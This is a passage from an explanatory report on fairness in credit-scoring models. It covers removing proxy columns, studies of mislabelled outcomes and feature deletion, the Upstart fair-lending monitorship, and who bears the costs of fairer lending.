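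The lender should therefore repeat both the feature tests and the decision metrics each time it retrains the model, before the new version goes live. If it uses a learned correction, it has to refit that too, because the old one was fitted to the old values. Some changes require a retest even if the model isn't retrained. A new cutoff can immediately change the adverse impact ratio, and a marketing campaign in a new region can turn a harmless feature into a proxy by changing who applies.

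## What removing proxies costs and gains

In recent tests on loan and census data, deleting one column lowered a model's AUC by between 0 and 0.08. Gaps between groups sometimes narrowed a lot, sometimes hardly changed and sometimes grew. Much of this variation depends on whether the other columns contain the same information and whether the outcomes recorded in the training data are correct.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

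Ceccon and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets to compare three suspected causes of unfair models, which were too few members of a group in the training data, incorrect records about that group, and proxies. They corrupted only the training data, and measured the gap between groups in the share of truly favourable outcomes that the model identified.

Removing people from the data had the least effect. In the census income data, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with everyone included, 0.09 with 80% of the women removed, and 0.21 with all the women removed. Removing everyone unmarried narrowed the gap between married and unmarried people from 0.36 to 0.29. In the other tables, removing the whole disadvantaged group changed the gap by at most 0.05.

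Wrong records did far more damage. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners did as much harm as leaving out all the women. With a fifth of the records wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data was sometimes better, and it narrowed the marital-status gap by a further 0.13. The results for crime and German credit pointed the same way but varied a lot between runs.

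Ceccon and colleagues don't want their result used to justify collecting less data about minorities. They reduced the size of each group as a whole, whereas Liu, Khalil and Goel, who did find wider gaps, removed particular kinds of people, such as women with long working hours. Removing those women distorts the data about women as well as reducing it.

Strong proxies alone did not produce a wide gap in every table, but they made incorrect records much more harmful. Deleting the column most correlated with marital status considerably narrowed the gaps in the income data. Doing the same for ethnicity in an employment survey, where the proxies were weak, had almost no effect.

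The combination can make removing a proxy look like a loss when it is a gain. Suppose the lender with two areas earns 12 on every repaid loan and loses 88 on every default, so it breaks even at a 12% default rate, its cutoff. According to its records in Case 1, it makes 8,000 if it uses the postcode and lends only in South, and nothing if it deletes the postcode and lends to everyone. Now suppose that group A's true default rate is 10%, not the 20% in the records, because staff marked people who paid late as defaulters. Lending only in South then earns 12,000, and lending to everyone earns 20,000. Deleting the postcode therefore raises profit by 8,000, although the lender's test shows a loss of 8,000.

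More testing on the same records would not reveal the mistake, so Ceccon and colleagues advise model builders to look for several measures of the outcome, such as a default flag and the amount eventually repaid, and to compare them.

### What one column is worth

In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici trained four kinds of model on 446,902 mortgage applications filed in New York State in 2017. The models used 13 columns, not including race, to predict whether the lender denied the application. About 9% of applicants were in the minority racial group. The researchers deleted one column at a time and retrained the models.

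Two of the columns are useful to compare: the minority share of the population in the applicant's neighbourhood, which is one of the most obvious proxies for race, and the purpose of the loan.

| Column deleted | Model | Change in AUC | Change in fairness score (higher is more equal) | Distance between the groups' errors (lower is more equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | Logistic regression | −0.003 | −0.003 | 79 → 64 |
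| Minority share | Random forest | −0.001 | −0.015 | 19 → 13 |
| Minority share | Gradient boosting | +0.001 | −0.001 | 73 → 68 |
| Minority share | Neural network | −0.002 | +0.002 | 70 → 72 |
| Loan purpose | Logistic regression | −0.076 | +0.027 | 79 → 137 |
| Loan purpose | Random forest | −0.054 | +0.083 | 19 → 41 |
| Loan purpose | Gradient boosting | −0.051 | +0.013 | 73 → 94 |
| Loan purpose | Neural network | −0.056 | +0.017 | 70 → 90 |

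Deleting the minority share barely reduced accuracy and changed little else, presumably because the models still had several other columns about the neighbourhood, such as its income level and number of owner-occupied homes.

Atif and Giudici conclude that deleting loan purpose makes the models considerably fairer but much less accurate. The fairness score rose, but in all four models so did the distance between the two groups' errors, which they use to test for significance. They also warn that the fairness score can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, as it is here. If the distance is the better measure, a lender that deleted loan purpose would lose a lot of accuracy and make its errors less equal between the groups.

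The AUCs in this study measure how well a model reproduces lenders' past refusals, not how much money lenders would lose. If some of those refusals were discriminatory, a model's AUC may be lower partly because it no longer reproduces them.

Sharma measured the effect of deleting a proxy on synthetic data, so he knew how strongly the column indicated group membership and how well it predicted the target. Deleting a strong proxy lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 when the column was a good predictor of the target, and by 0.003 to 0.012 when it was a weak one. How strongly the column indicated the group had much less effect on the loss in AUC.

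Some tables require little trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) scored each column for its effect on accuracy and on fairness between men and women. In the census income data, weekly working hours were important for accuracy but also biased. In a table of 1,000 German borrowers, loan length and size predicted credit risk well and were fair to both sexes.

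Instead of retraining a model without a column, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, keep the trained model and give every applicant the same value for that column. They tested this on retail borrowers, with gender as the protected attribute. Without gender as an input, most models passed their fairness tests, but some very flexible ones failed, and the choice of training settings strongly affected the results. Neutralising one column sometimes made a failing model pass while keeping its accuracy, and it worked better than retraining without the column. Atif and Giudici, summarising a later version of the work, attribute this partly to related columns, which can take over the role of the deleted one after retraining.

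Neutralising can make the average score wrong, and a ranking measure such as AUC won't show the error. If the lender in Case 2 gives everyone South's value, everyone scores 8%, and the lender expects 800 defaults among 10,000 borrowers when 1,040 will happen. A bank that sets its interest rates from neutralised scores could undercharge. Retraining without the postcode gives everyone the correct average of 10.4%.

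Lin and Booth tested their method for data without group labels on the census income data, COMPAS and a medical dataset on irregular heartbeats. They report much smaller gaps between groups for a modest loss of accuracy. But the method makes several estimates of who belongs to which group, and for yes/no outcomes it can choose the one under which the groups come out most alike. The results may then look fair because the chosen estimate puts people in the wrong groups.

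### Earlier studies and what followed

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied default on US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). When they replaced a logistic regression with more flexible machine learning, the gains in accuracy went disproportionately to white and Asian borrowers. In their simulated credit market, the gap in interest rates between those borrowers and Black and Hispanic ones grew. They attributed most of the change to the flexible model capturing more accurately how ordinary financial columns relate to default. They attributed less of it to what Hurlin and colleagues describe as triangulation, in which a model infers race from combinations of innocuous columns. If that is right, deleting proxies for race would have closed little of the new gap.

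The result may not hold everywhere. In a large British credit dataset, Bono and colleagues found that machine learning was more accurate than older scorecards and did not systematically worsen fairness between groups.

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2022), Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann compared ways of making scorecards fairer and measured the cost in profit. They concluded that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. They recommended comparing error rates between groups, because wrongly refusing a good customer and wrongly accepting a bad one cost different amounts. Hurlin and colleagues have since used their method of plotting fairness against performance and keeping only the models that no other model beats on both.

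Removing a column can lower accuracy slightly on average but greatly for some people. Khani and Liang proved this for one simple kind of model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2021). When a table has more columns than rows, many different models fit the training data perfectly, and the training algorithm selects one with small weights. Deleting an irrelevant column changes which model it selects. The new model may rely more on other irrelevant columns and make more mistakes, mostly on one group. They found the same pattern in tests on online comments and photographs of faces. Most lending tables have far more rows than columns, so the proof applies to them less directly, but the result is still a good reason to measure accuracy for each group after deleting a column.

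The most encouraging results come from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), who studied public programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places, in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the selection separately for each group, which gave people in need about the same chance of being chosen whatever their group, and accuracy hardly changed. This fits what Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley proved about separate cutoffs, but the result doesn't apply to US lenders, who aren't allowed to use separate cutoffs.

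For lenders, the more relevant successor is a 2024 paper by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun. They searched for less discriminatory linear models using consumer finance data and found that ordinary training can produce gaps that a lender could have avoided without exceeding fixed limits on errors.

### Upstart's school column

The Upstart monitorship is the best-documented case of a company and its critics arguing over such costs. A review by Senator Warren's office found that the education data in Upstart's model included the school an applicant had attended. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, one of the two advocacy groups in the case, published a study concluding that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the findings.

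Before the monitorship began, Upstart kept the school column but changed how it grouped schools. It had used the average admission test scores of new students, and it switched to the average income of graduates. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving schools, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Each school is now compared with the average for its own type. For example, if graduates average $40,000 at minority-serving schools and $50,000 elsewhere, a minority-serving school averaging $44,000 is 10% above the average for its type and is treated the same as a school of the other type averaging $55,000.

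This cancels the average difference between the two types of school. It doesn't help Black graduates of mostly white colleges, and it requires Upstart to classify schools by race. Earnest instead agreed to drop its school variables.

Relman Colfax found no close proxies among the individual columns. Some could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but they seemed useful mostly for other reasons, and Upstart agreed to cap some of them more tightly. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, Relman Colfax's threshold for looking further. Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

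The firm then searched for alternatives by dropping different sets of columns and changing the training settings. It focused on two of the results, which it compared with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error (Upstart's own measure) | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
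| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher than before | At least 0.90 |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so both alternative models would have raised its income, while the banks and investors who fund the loans would have earned less. Upstart would have lost income later if the funders had taken their money elsewhere.

The profit figures are biased towards the existing model, because they are based on the assumption that it is exactly right about every applicant. Under that assumption, any borrower whom only the alternative model accepts counts as a bad risk. Nobody could test the assumption, because Upstart had no repayment data on people it had refused.

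Relman Colfax also tested a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative over time, training both on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. The firm admits that it chose the alternative's columns using later data, which may have helped the alternative.

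### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Relman Colfax estimated that Upstart's average error had a standard error of 10 points, so the average could easily have come out 10 points higher or lower with different test data. The firm argued that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it launches a model, so it should also accept a fairer model whose error is within 10 points of the existing one. Model 2 meets this standard, but Model 4 doesn't.

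Upstart compares two models by the differences in their error on the same test samples. Suppose the existing model's error is 480, 500 and 520 points on three samples, and the alternative's is 485, 505 and 525. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is reliably worse, because its error is 5 points higher each time. Relman Colfax would conclude that 5 points is small compared with the 20-point swings between samples that Upstart already tolerates. Both are right about the numbers, but they disagree about whether a small but real loss should count.

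Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. But hardly any alternative model can meet its standard, because training has already optimised the existing model on the same measure. Relman Colfax warned that, under that standard, even an elaborate search for alternatives could become "window-dressing".

The firm's own standard has a different weakness because the permitted loss depends on how the lender runs the test. With 15 test samples instead of five, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and Model 2 still passes, but only narrowly. A fixed limit on lost profit, or on extra defaults per thousand loans, would be harder to manipulate.

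The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the parties noted that Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart never had to decide on Model 2, because it updated its own model before the analysis was finished. It proposed a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, based partly on where applicants lived, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

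No court has settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. The question has become less pressing for personal loans like Upstart's since the 2026 federal credit rule abolished the effects test.

### Why fairness is cheap in some data and expensive in others

A score that treats two groups alike among people with the same outcome can still have a different average in each group if their default rates differ. Suppose that in both groups defaulters score 30% on average and repayers 10%. If 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, group A's average score is 14% and group B's is 12%. The 2-point difference is the gap in default rates (10 points) multiplied by the gap in scores between defaulters and repayers (20 points). The lender can shrink it only by treating the groups differently among people with the same outcome or by making the score less informative.

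*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a general version of this result for any set of features. The combined unfairness is at least the gap in outcome rates multiplied by the strength of the features' predictive signal, so this minimum is low when groups have similar outcome rates. In Ceccon and colleagues' employment survey, 57% of white people and 50% of others had jobs. The gap was much wider in the income data, where 31% of men and 11% of women earned over $50,000.

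The floor applies to the outcomes as recorded, and a particular lender's model may not have reached it. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, points out that a trade-off is inevitable only if nobody can make the model more accurate for the group it serves worst. Other researchers have improved both accuracy and fairness by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. In Case 2, the lender with two areas also improved both when it replaced the postcode with each applicant's repayment record. Where many models are about equally accurate, searching for a fairer one takes little more than computing time.

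Removal can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Suppose 1,000 members of group A have no credit file, but the lender knows whether each has paid rent on time. The rent column is a proxy if most people who supply it are in group A. The 500 members who paid on time have a 6% risk of default, and the other 500 have a 26% risk. The lender approves the first 500 if it keeps the column, but if it removes the column, all 1,000 score 16% and are refused.

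### Who pays

When the lender with two areas deletes the postcode, it gains 4,000 borrowers in North, of whom 560 default in both cases. Its profit falls by 8,000 if its records are right. If investors have bought the loans, they bear that loss.

Another 3,440 people in North get a loan and repay it. In Case 1, 1,280 of them are in group A and 2,160 in group B, so most of those who benefit are outside the group the change was meant to help. The 560 who default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them, with debts they can't pay and a damaged credit record. In Case 1, 320 of these are in group A.

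The lender may try to recover the 8,000 by charging more. That comes to about 0.91 for each of the 8,800 borrowers who repay in Case 1, on loans that earn the lender 12 each. About three-fifths of those borrowers live in South, so they would pay most of the cost of lending in North. If the lender keeps the postcode, the people who lose out are instead the 3,440 in North who would have repaid but can't borrow.
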